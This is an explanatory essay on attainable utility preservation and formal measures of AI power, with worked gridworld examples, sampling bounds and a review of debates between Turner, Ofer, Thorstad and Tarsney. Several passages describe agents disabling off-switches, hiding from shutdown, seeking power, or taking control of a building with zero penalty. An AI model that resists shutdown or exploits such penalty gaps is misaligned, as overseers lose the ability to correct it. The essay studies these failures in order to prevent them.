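# Whether rewards over a few learned features can stand in for power over all goals

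## Agents, rewards and the penalty on changed abilities

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for training an AI agent to do a task without causing lasting damage. The agent loses reward when an action changes how well it could achieve a set of goals it was not asked to pursue. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the method and tested it in small grid worlds, generating these other goals by giving every possible situation its own random reward. This is impractical in a world with billions of situations, so *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used one or a few goals, built from numbers that a neural network had learned to extract from pictures of a game.

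Formal theories of power in AI define an agent's power as its average ability over a vast range of goals, a range not set by a network. This raises the question of when an agent's abilities on the small learned set track that average. If they don't, an agent could lose or gain a great deal of power without any change in its abilities on the small set.

### Values and Q-values

AUP is a method in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. A *state* is a complete description of the agent's situation, and an *action* is one of the choices available in that state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. A *reward function* gives a number to each state, or to each state and action, and represents one goal. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as one now,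 and a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, warn that the convention of treating a reward function as a goal can mislead, since reward in training may be better understood as reinforcing whatever computation led to it. The convention does little harm here, because the quantities below describe the best that any policy could do, regardless of the goals a particular trained agent ends up with.

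The first of them is the *optimal value*, or attainable utility, of a state s under a reward function R. It is the most discounted reward an agent can expect to collect from s onwards:

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The *Q-value* fixes the first action as well. It is the most the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then acts as well as possible for that goal:

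$$Q^*_R(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s')\right]$$

where s′ is the state that follows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ), as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out. That ceiling is 10 when γ is 0.9.

Suppose a robot stands in a doorway, with a desk across the room and a vase directly between them. The robot can wait, walk straight to the desk in one step and smash the vase, or take a side passage, which takes two steps and leaves the vase whole. It can also retrace its steps. A state records where the robot is (doorway, passage or desk) and whether the vase is whole, so there are six states. The robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the desk, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

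Being at the desk is worth 10. Walking straight there has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going by the passage has a Q-value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the robot walks straight there and smashes the vase. It has learned correctly, but its reward function doesn't depend on the vase.

### Why the penalty is on abilities

The obvious fix is to subtract reward when the robot breaks a vase, but a designer may not be able to think of everything else it could harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the vase to make this point, because a real room also has electrical sockets the robot might short and walls it might damage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) divides the designer's job into specifying what to do and specifying what not to do, and the list of things not to do has no natural end.

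They considered penalising change to the environment in general, but the amount of change depends on how the environment is described. A spinning fan, for example, can count as constant or as constantly changing. An agent penalised for any departure from the starting state will also resist changes made by other people.

AUP measures change by its effect on what the agent could still do. Turner and colleagues in 2019 described writing a reward function as a repeated game, in which designers supply a reward function, watch the agent, correct the reward and try again. A correction doesn't help if the agent has already broken the equipment in a factory, for example. The agent needs to still be able to pursue the correct reward function once the designers have written it.

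Nobody can measure that ability directly, because nobody has the correct function yet. The method protects other abilities instead. It assumes that abilities for different goals rise and fall together closely enough that protecting some arbitrary ones will protect the right one. For example, spilt paint makes it harder to achieve any goal that involves a clean floor, and wrecked equipment makes it harder to produce anything the equipment could have made.

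Using random goals was a bet. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Turner recalled that in 2019 he had no formal explanation of why they should have anything to do with the side effects people care about. His later theory of power grew out of that question.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on training networks to care for others, observes that AUP protects the agent's own options. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, made a similar point to Turner: a smashed vase looks like a loss to its owner, who can no longer put it on the table. Turner answered that if people can still redirect the robot, whatever it can still do for them limits their loss, though its abilities don't match their interests perfectly. The robot's possible actions are also much easier to write down than a human's. This answer seems reasonable, but it depends on people being able to correct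 the agent. If they can't, the agent may remain able to pursue the right goal but never do so.

### The formula

The designer supplies a finite set of *auxiliary rewards*, R₁ to Rₙ, which serve only to measure changes in ability. Write Δᵢ for the difference that an action makes to the i-th of them:

$$\Delta_i = Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) - Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

The agent then trains on this reward:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{|\Delta_1| + |\Delta_2| + \dots + |\Delta_n|}{n}$$

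Here R is the task reward and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. For each auxiliary reward Rᵢ, the formula takes the best the agent could do for that goal after action a, subtracts the best it could do after waiting one step, and drops the sign. The average of these differences over the set is the AUP penalty. The number λ, zero or more, sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task. (The 2019 version added the differences up and divided by a scale, typically the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards would not matter.)

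Suppose that the robot has two auxiliary rewards. The first pays 1 per step for being in the passage with the vase whole, and the second pays 1 per step for being in the doorway with the vase whole. These are the Q-values in the doorway at the start:

| Reward function | Wait | Straight to the desk | Side passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: at the desk | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Auxiliary: passage, vase whole | 8.1 | 0 | 9 |
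| Auxiliary: doorway, vase whole | 10 | 1 | 9.1 |

Walking straight changes the auxiliary Q-values by 8.1 and 9, for a penalty of 8.55. Stepping into the passage changes each by 0.9, for a penalty of 0.9. Over the whole trip, including the smaller penalty on the second leg, the straight route earns 9 − 8.55λ and the passage about 8.1 − 1.67λ. The robot takes the passage once λ exceeds roughly 0.13. If λ is above about 4.9, neither trip is worth the penalty, and the robot never leaves the doorway.

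The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, so the agent is not penalized for changes that would have happened anyway, like the movement of a clock's hands. Turner and colleagues also considered comparing against a world in which the agent had never acted. They found that this could give a robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt an incentive to collect its reward and then put the vase back. Making a fresh comparison at every step removes that incentive, but it works badly where doing nothing is disastrous. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

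A one-step comparison can also miss slow effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. Waiting barely reduces the agent's ability to achieve that goal, because the best policy for staying on would disable the switch on the next step anyway. Turner and colleagues put the penalty for disabling the switch at 1 in this case, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1−γ), or 250 at their discount factor. To address this, they let both branches run for several steps, with the agent doing nothing, before comparing them.

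The penalty uses the absolute value of the change in ability, so that it discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. This means penalizing gains as well as losses, even though nobody minds if the agent gets better at the right goal. If doing nothing would let people switch the agent off, hiding from them leaves it far more able than waiting would. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage hiding, but a penalty on absolute change discourages it strongly. Krakovna and colleagues saw both behaviours in a gridworld with an off-switch, when they compared the agent's situation with one in which it had done nothing from the start. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any difference left it alone. They noted that penalizing any difference also gets in the way of changes that people want.

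The formula takes the absolute value of each change before averaging, so the penalty can differ from the change in average ability. In the table, stepping into the passage raises one auxiliary Q-value by 0.9 and lowers the other by 0.9, so average ability does not change, but the penalty is 0.9. The penalty is always at least as large as the change in the average. A small penalty therefore guarantees that average ability over the same goals has barely changed, but a large penalty can occur whether or not it has. This matters when comparing the penalty with POWER, the theory's measure of average ability, which averages without taking absolute values.

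*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which sets out a design for AI assistants that accept correction, includes a similar formula that averages absolute changes over auxiliary utilities.

### Rewards built from an encoder's outputs

In the six-state room, a designer can give each state its own random reward and compute the Q-values exactly. SafeLife, the grid-based game that Turner and colleagues used in 2020, has billions of states. If every state had an unrelated reward, the agent could not use what it learned about one state's reward to predict another's, and it would need an impractical amount of experience to learn the Q-values.

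An *encoder* is a neural network that compresses an observation into a few numbers, called *features*. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car. A good encoder would keep the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and the state of the traffic lights, and discard the colour of the buildings.

Write φ₁(s), …, φ_d(s) for the d features of a state. A *feature reward* is a weighted sum of them:

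$$R_w(s) = w_1\varphi_1(s) + w_2\varphi_2(s) + \dots + w_d\varphi_d(s)$$

Each choice of weights gives one goal. Turner and colleagues used the encoder's output as the auxiliary reward when there was only one output, and drew each weight at random between 0 and 1 when there were more. The resulting reward follows regularities in what the agent sees, so a network may be able to learn its Q-values.

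Another argument for features, besides ease of learning, is that they can describe what people care about. On AXRP, Filan gave the example of a world containing a gas, where people care about temperature and pressure but not the position of each molecule. Random rewards over molecular positions would measure abilities that don't matter to anyone. Turner thought auxiliary goals should be of the same type as a useful objective, which probably means stating them in terms of objects and features.

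These results depend on what the encoder discards. Suppose the robot's encoder has a single output, 1 at the desk and 0 elsewhere, and the auxiliary reward is that output times a weight w. The straight route now incurs a total penalty of 0.9|w| and the passage 0.81|w|, before multiplying by λ. After penalties, the passage earns exactly nine tenths of what the straight route earns, so the robot takes the straight route and smashes the vase at every value of λ for which it moves at all.

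### Four substitutions

Getting from "preserve the ability to achieve all goals" to the penalty that an agent in a large world trains on takes four substitutions. Here Δ_R denotes the difference Q\*_R(s,a) − Q\*_R(s,∅).

1. "All goals" becomes a *reward distribution* 𝒟, a probability distribution over reward functions that fixes how much each goal counts. There is no neutral way to count goals, so somebody has to choose 𝒟. The ideal penalty is then the average of |Δ_R| over 𝒟.
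2. That distribution shrinks to feature rewards. The average now runs only over weights w, and goals that depend on anything the encoder discards drop out.
3. A handful of draws, sometimes a single one, represents the feature rewards.
4. Learned estimates, written with a hat, replace the exact Q-values.

In symbols:

$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}|\Delta_R| \;\;\to\;\; \mathbb{E}_{w}|\Delta_{R_w}| \;\;\to\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\Delta_{R_{w_i}}| \;\;\to\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat{\Delta}_{R_{w_i}}|$$

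Each substitution can fail separately, and getting one right does not fix another. With the desk-only encoder, the robot would still smash the vase even with a thousand draws of w and perfect Q-values, because no choice of weights can recover information the encoder dropped. If the encoder does record the vase, an unlucky draw can still cause a failure. If the one auxiliary reward happened to favor a broken vase, the penalty would be 0.9 for smashing it and about 1.5 for taking the careful route. Even with good features and many draws, errors in the estimated Q-values can spoil the result. The penalty is the difference between two learned values. Many of the values in the table lie between 8 and 10, while the differences between waiting and a harmless step are 0.9. A 10% error in one value, unless it cancels in the subtraction, is about as large as the difference the penalty is supposed to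 measure.

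## What "power over all goals" means

The first of the four substitutions replaces "all goals" with a reward distribution 𝒟, and it comes before any question about features or sampling. If the average over 𝒟 is a poor measure of power, a small set of goals that tracks this average is not thereby a good one.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave this average its standard form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start from a prominent philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An optimal value measures the agent's ability to achieve one goal, so they average it over many goals.

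### Average optimal value and POWER

The *average optimal value* of a state s is

$$V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s)\right]$$

For each reward function, V\*_R is the value of the best policy for that function alone. The formula then averages these values over the reward functions. A state therefore scores well if the agent could do many different things from there, even if no single policy does well on all the functions.

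Turner and colleagues found two faults in this quantity as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the state where the agent already is, which no action can change. It also tends to grow without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. If rewards average one half, a robot stuck in one place has an average optimal value of 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99, but it has no control over its future in either case. Their measure, POWER, corrects both faults:

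$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting R(s) leaves the rewards from the next step onwards. Their discount weights are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by (1−γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the reward per step that the agent can secure from the next step on. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

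As an illustration, take three states. State A leads in one step to a single *absorbing* state, which the agent can never leave. State B leads to a choice of two absorbing states, and state C to a choice of three. Every state has its own reward, an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. From any of the three, the best policy is to move to the absorbing state with the highest reward, M, and collect M at every step from then on. So the optimal value is R(s) + γM/(1−γ), and POWER is simply the expected value of M. The best of n draws falls below x with probability xⁿ, so

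$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

| State | Absorbing states on offer | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 50 | 1/2 |
| B | 2 | 6.5 | 66.5 | 2/3 |
| C | 3 | 7.25 | 74.75 | 3/4 |

The discount factor cancels out of POWER here. Each extra option adds less to POWER than the one before, and a fourth would add only 1/20.

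POWER depends on how often the agent can be in each state it can reach, as well as on how many states it can reach. Turner and colleagues describe a state where the agent can either stay put or move to a neighbouring state, from which it has to come straight back. It can therefore spend at most every other step in the neighbouring state. With independent uniform rewards, POWER at the first state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. This is more than for a dead end and less than for a free choice between two states.

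Smashing the vase also lowers POWER. In the previous section's six-state room, travelling time stops mattering as γ approaches 1, and POWER becomes the expected reward of the best state the robot can reach and stay in. The robot can reach all six states while the vase is whole, but only the three broken-vase states after smashing it, so POWER falls from 6/7 to 3/4. Steps that the robot can undo lower POWER much less. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

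The link to AUP is simple when every state's reward comes from the same distribution. An action's effect on a Q-value is γ times the difference between the values of the two states that follow, one after acting and one after waiting. The expected rewards of those two states are equal and cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_R] = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\left(\text{POWER}(s_a) - \text{POWER}(s_\varnothing)\right)$$

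where s_a is the state after the action and s_∅ the state after doing nothing. If acting leads to state A and waiting leads to state C, POWER is lower by 1/4, and at γ = 0.9 the Q-values are lower by about 2 on average. The ideal AUP penalty, which drops the signs before averaging, is at least that large.

All of this assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. Turner and colleagues point out that it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery just because some policy has you buying the winning ticket. So they also define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows. In their example, the agent ends up in one of five absorbing states after two moves, but reaching each of two of those states takes one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4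 once the agent has learned to reach the three easy states, and an agent that knew everything would have 5/6. In a large world, AUP uses learned Q-values, so it tracks something closer to this second version.

### The choice of distribution

These examples use uniform draws, and other distributions give very different POWER values. Suppose, as Turner and colleagues do in one example, that 𝒟 puts all its weight on a single reward function, which assigns 1 to one dead-end state and 0 to every other state. That dead end then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and any state from which the agent can't reach it has a POWER of 0. The online essay *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies* objects that POWER is too sensitive to the chosen distribution.

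A less contrived distribution can have a similar effect. Suppose the robot's reward is w at the desk and 0 elsewhere, whatever the state of the vase, with w uniform between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the robot's POWER approaches 1/2 whether the vase is whole or broken. The loss from 6/7 to 3/4 disappears, even though only the distribution has changed.

*Empowerment*, a measure from information theory, avoids the choice by leaving goals out altogether. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent could bring about in n steps. Turner and colleagues object that somebody has to choose n, and they give a case where the answer keeps changing as n alternates between even and odd. Empowerment can also miss how choices combine over time. It assigns equal scores to two states even though the agent can choose an early and a late outcome independently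 from one state, while from the other the first choice settles the second. Since empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes, it also still depends on which differences between outcomes matter.

### Comparing states across an orbit

Turner and colleagues' own answer is to avoid relying on any one distribution. They take an arbitrary distribution and consider its *orbit*, the set of all versions produced by permuting which states get which rewards. They then compare the number of versions in which one state has strictly more POWER than another with the number in which it has strictly less.

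Let a be the absorbing state of A in the table, and let b₁ and b₂ be those of B. Suppose the reward is 1 at a and 0 elsewhere, which favours A. There are five states, so the orbit has five versions of this reward, each with the 1 at a different state. A and B tie in the two versions with the reward at A or B itself, because POWER leaves out the reward of the present state. Of the other three versions, A has more POWER in one (the reward at a) and B has more in two (the reward at b₁ or b₂).

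The same thing happens with every other starting distribution. If A has more POWER than B under some reward function, then a has a higher reward than both b₁ and b₂. Swapping the rewards of a and b₁ gives b₁ the highest reward, so B now has more POWER than A. Repeating the swap restores the original, so each version that favours A is paired with a different version that favours B. At least as many versions therefore favour B as favour A.

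The general theorem extends this argument. Each policy, followed from a given state, produces a list of how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted. A list is useful if it is the single best one for some reward function. If swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every useful list available from one state into one available from another, the second state has more POWER than the first in at least as many versions of the reward distribution as it has less. When each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states changes nothing, so the orbit has one member and the second state has at least as much POWER as the first, as in the table.

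This is a good answer to the dead-end example, which is an unusual member of its own orbit. But being better under most permutations is different from having a higher average, because counting permutations ignores the size of the differences. Suppose one state leads to the absorbing state x, and another leads to y or z with equal probability. Neither gives the agent any choice. If x, y and z receive the rewards 0, 0.9 and 1 in each of the six possible orders, the first state is better in four of them, because x beats the average of the other two whenever it gets 0.9 or 1. Averaged over all six orders, however, the two states are equal. If the middle reward is 0.1 instead of 0.9, the second state is better in four of the six, and the averages are still equal.

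In a related example from Turner and colleagues, the action that leads to more POWER is less likely to be optimal. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east to one with a POWER of 2/3. But going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, because going north is a detour for most reward functions. They describe the probability of being optimal as something like a median, whereas POWER is a mean. The AUP penalty is also a mean, of absolute changes, so a theorem about majorities doesn't by itself determine how large the penalty will be.

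The count also treats every permutation as equally important. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be much more likely to specify some versions than others. Counting a permuted version also only makes sense if somebody could have it as a goal. This is a problem for rewards built from features, because moving rewards between states usually produces a reward function that no choice of weights can express.

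### Worlds in which every option has the same POWER

A commenter writing as Ofer argued in an online discussion of the theorems that independent rewards make POWER useless in many complicated worlds, although such rewards look like the obvious neutral choice.

Suppose that every state offers the same number of actions, and every sequence of actions leads to a different state. The states then form a tree with the same number of branches at every fork. Two states at the same distance from the root have futures of the same shape, and independent rewards don't favour any state over another, so the two have the same POWER. In a finite tree, POWER falls as the agent runs out of forks, but it falls equally along every branch. So no action gives the agent more power than another action available in the same state.

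It's easy to turn an ordinary world into a tree like this. Ofer's example was a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, two routes to the same place lead to different states, because the blog posts differ. Suppose the six-state room contains a log of everything the robot has done, and the robot has the same number of actions everywhere. Smashing the vase then leaves the robot with as many possible futures as walking round it, so its POWER is the same whether or not it breaks the vase.

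The AUP penalty fails here too. Taking an action and doing nothing lead into separate branches of the same shape, so the difference between their values has the same distribution whichever action the agent takes. Averaged over independent rewards, the penalty for smashing the vase equals the penalty for taking the side passage. Every action other than doing nothing gets this same penalty, so the penalty contains no information about side effects.

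Turner replied in a post, *MDPs are not subjective*, that people can't add states to the model whenever they like. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a formal model made up of states, actions and transition probabilities.) The agent's encoding of its observations and actions, together with the dynamics of the task, determines the states. For example, saying that the game-over screen in Pac-Man is five googolplex different states makes a false claim about the agent's encoding. Turner adds that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately, because dying would make so many end states available.

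I think this answers the objection that the modeller's choices are arbitrary, as long as the encoding is known. But some encodings contain a record of the past. Ofer pointed out that a security camera in the room could replace the log if its recordings were part of the state, and that a state listing the position of every atom might contain such a record automatically.

Turner accepted the mathematics for that case but disputed the choice of goals. If the original independent rewards over the six states of the room are carried over to the room with the log, they are no longer independent, because each reward function gives the same reward to states that differ only in the log. Under this distribution every optimal value stays the same, and smashing the vase reduces POWER by as much as it did without the log. Both Turner and Ofer mentioned giving more weight to simpler reward functions as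 a more realistic alternative to independent draws. Ofer also agreed that the argument fails where an agent can lose its influence over the world, for instance by being shut down, because the tree then stops branching.

The philosopher David Thorstad uses the same dependence on counting states to argue against the theorems. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. The states differ only in some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has, say, nine states and the agent can stay in any of them, independent uniform rewards give the agent a POWER of 9/10 there, compared with 2/3 in a room with two states. By the counting argument, most agents should want to enter Dreamland.

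Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. If the agent would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to get rid of dangerous agents. Turner's remark about Pac-Man suggests that he would accept the second option for an agent whose rewards could distinguish the states. Either way, Dreamland is a problem for using independent rewards to measure useful ability, because an agent's average ability rises there even though all it can do is count sheep.

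### Goals over whole histories

The log made past actions part of the state. Turner got the same result by letting goals depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations.

In a smaller version of his example, an agent presses a button five times, choosing between two buttons each time. If it presses the left button first, its screen freezes permanently. If it presses the right button first, each later press changes the picture in its own way. After the first press, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sequences for the other four.

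If goals depend only on what the agent sees, freezing the screen leaves one possible history, and keeping it running leaves 16. If every history has its own independent random value, freezing the screen is best with probability 1/17. Now suppose that goals can also depend on which buttons the agent pressed. After freezing the screen, the agent can't change the picture, but it can still press left or right four times, and each of the 16 possible sequences now counts as a separate history. Both options then leave 16 histories, so freezing the screen is best with probability 1/2.

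Turner concluded that agents with goals of the second kind have no general tendency to keep their options open, and that their optimal behaviour would look like "random twitching". The tendency is very strong for goals over observations alone, and moderate for ordinary rewards over states. He later described this work as technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because trained agents aren't optimal and reward functions aren't goals. That is a serious problem for using the result to forecast behaviour, but a less serious one for using it to measure ability.

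Power over literally all goals isn't useful to measure. If every possible preference about the agent's own button presses counts equally, an agent with a frozen screen is as powerful as one with a working screen. An average that falls when an agent loses control has to leave out some goals or give them less weight. Rewards over the six states of the room already do this, since they ignore how the robot got where it is. Rewards built from features leave out more goals, because they give the same reward to any two states with the same feature values. This can improve the measure if the features ignore the log and record the vase, but it can be disastrous if they ignore the vase.

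### Which goals should count

Anyone who chooses the distribution needs a reason for the choice. Thorstad's main complaint on this point is that Turner and colleagues assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. We want to know how agents will behave given the choices that designers actually make, and we can't learn that by counting permutations. Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Under most permutations of the correct moral values, one of the harmful options has the highest value, but this is no reason to expect a reasonably moral person to harm her.

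Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this. They wrote that we should expect a reward function chosen without prior information to encourage power-seeking under their conditions, but that designers do have information and try to specify good rewards. They added that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find. Thorstad replies that they need a separate argument for this difficulty. In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour and showed that similar tendencies arise whenever decision-making is *retargetable*, roughly meaning that changing some parameter can redirect it towards different outcomes. This result covers many more kinds of agent, but which parameter settings are likely remains an open question. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad still holds that the theorems don't establish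 what the argument for existential risk requires.

It is fair to ask critics of a probability distribution for a better one. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who is himself sceptical that most goals favour seeking power, spread probability over an imaginary agent's desires using the most natural distribution he could think of. When readers objected, he asked which distribution they would use instead.

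For AUP, we can at least outline an answer. The method only needs to keep the designers' eventual reward function achievable, not to predict the agent's goals, so the relevant distribution describes the designers' uncertainty about that function. We can then treat Thorstad's objection as advice to base the distribution on what we know about designers, who are unlikely to want a particular sequence of button presses and fairly likely to want an unbroken vase.

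Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what follows if we know nothing about an agent's goals except that it has some. Tarsney represents this ignorance with three conditions on the distribution of utility functions: permuting the outcomes doesn't change it, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes. These conditions are enough to show that an agent is more likely than not to choose a set of options over a smaller set contained in it, but not enough to rank every pair of situations.

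Tarsney's proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one does better in the first situation, where it is certain to get what it wants, than in the second, where its chance is 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Permuting the outcomes doesn't change either comparison, so which situation gives more power depends on how many agents are easy to please and how many are hard to please.

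This affects the size of the AUP penalty even where the ranking is clear. In the example with states A, B and C, each absorbing state could independently have a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. If that probability is 0.01, POWER is about 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, so C has three times the POWER of A. If it is 0.99, POWER is 0.99 in A and above 0.999 in both B and C, so losing two of C's three options hardly matters. At the same λ, an agent trained with the second distribution would give up those options for a much smaller task reward.

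Tarsney thinks the choice of distribution matters less when an agent could gain absolute power (the ability to bring about any outcome for certain) or something close to it. An agent with absolute power can achieve every goal at least as well as before, and most goals much better. The same should be true of auxiliary rewards, except for goals the agent can already achieve in full. Suppose the robot's only auxiliary reward is for being at the desk, and it is already there. Its optimal value for that reward is 10, the maximum. If it can take control of the whole building without leaving the desk, that value is still 10, so the penalty for taking control is zero.

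## How a few sampled goals approximate the average

Nobody can compute the AUP penalty for every reward function in 𝒟, so a designer samples a few and averages over those. To isolate the error this introduces, we assume for now that the goals come straight from 𝒟, with a separate reward for every state and no encoder, and that the agent knows its exact Q-values.

The sample then estimates the ideal penalty, the average of |Δ_R| over 𝒟. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, treats the AUP penalty as a Monte Carlo estimate (an estimate from random draws) of this average. Up to a factor of γ, the average equals what he calls the *attainable utility distance* between the outcome of acting and the outcome of waiting. It can differ greatly from the change in POWER, however many goals the designer draws.

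### The penalty and the change in POWER

The ideal penalty is at least as large as the absolute change in average ability, as the first section explained. The two are equal if an action moves every goal's value in the same direction, and the penalty is larger if some goals gain and others lose.

As an illustration, put a robot on a conveyor belt between two rooms that have no exit. If it waits, the belt carries it into the left room. If it acts, it steps into the right room. Each room is a single state with its own reward, an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The robot has a POWER of 1/2 in either room, so acting doesn't change its POWER. But a given reward function almost always pays more in one room than in the other, and the average gap per step is

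$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 |x-y|\,dx\,dy = \frac{1}{3}$$

At γ = 0.9, acting changes a Q-value by 0.9 × 10 × 1/3 = 3 on average, out of a maximum of 10.

In the six-state room with γ close to 1, smashing the vase only takes options away, so it helps no goal in the long run. The penalty per step therefore equals the loss of POWER, 6/7 − 3/4, or about 0.11. The ideal penalty for choosing the right room over the left is about three times as large.

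The online essay *Attainable Utility Preservation* cites the inequality to support the view that the penalty depends mainly on changes in power, and that small shifts in many separate values matter less. The inequality can't establish this, because it sets a minimum for the penalty but no maximum. In the two-room example, the whole penalty comes from goals whose gains and losses cancel. This isn't necessarily a fault in AUP, because half of all goals lose when the robot steps into the right room, and the designers' goal may be one of them.

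### How many goals one action needs

To put all reward functions on one scale, multiply every value by 1−γ. Values then lie between 0 and 1, as rewards do. Write δ_R for the change that an action makes on this scale. For n independent draws, Turner applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded random numbers strays from its expected value:

$$\Pr\left(\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_{R_i}| - \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}|\delta_R|\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

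Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the error that the sample stays within 95% of the time, ε = √(ln 40 / 2n).

| Goals drawn | Error bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.25 |
| 185 | 0.10 |
| 738 | 0.05 |

Sampling one goal guarantees only that the error is at most 1, which is always true. Thirty goals are too few to guarantee that the designer could tell the vase's 0.11 from zero. Halving the error takes four times as many goals.

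These numbers are pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which an action changes some goals by 1 and others by 0. Most actions produce less variation. In the two-room example, the changes have a standard deviation of about 0.24, so by the usual normal approximation 22 draws reduce the error to 0.1, compared with the 185 in the table. Five draws are enough to detect that the action had an effect, since their average falls below 0.1 in only about one sample in 190.

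Sampling works worst when an action greatly affects a few goals and leaves the rest unaffected. Suppose the agent can choose among 20 absorbing states, and an action closes off one of them. A random goal is affected only if that state had the highest reward under it, which has a probability of 1/20. The penalty is therefore zero in 77% of samples of five goals and in 21% of samples of 30.

This is a tiny error in estimating the average, because the true penalty is only 1/420 per step. A larger sample would only bring the estimate closer to 1/420. If the designers' reward function is a typical draw from 𝒟, they have little to worry about, because they have only a 1 in 20 chance of wanting the lost state. If they do want that state, the problem is in 𝒟, and drawing more goals from it won't help.

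The table also covers only one action in one state. An agent in training tries many actions, and the training process favours any harmful one whose penalty the sample happens to underestimate. So the estimate has to be good for all of them at once. Adding up the probabilities of failure gives a sufficient number of goals for m state-action pairs:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2m/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of 0.1, this requires 415 goals for 100 pairs, 876 for a million and 1,221 for a billion. The number grows slowly because the same goals are used for every action, but the agent has to learn a separate Q-function for each goal.

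Relying on a single auxiliary goal is risky when the agent faces many choices. In a hundred copies of the choice between two rooms, each with its own pair of rooms, one goal leaves an 87% chance that at least one pair differs by less than 0.01 per step, so the agent could make that swap with almost no penalty. With five goals, the chance that any pair's average difference is that small is below 1 in 100,000.

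### Moves the agent can undo

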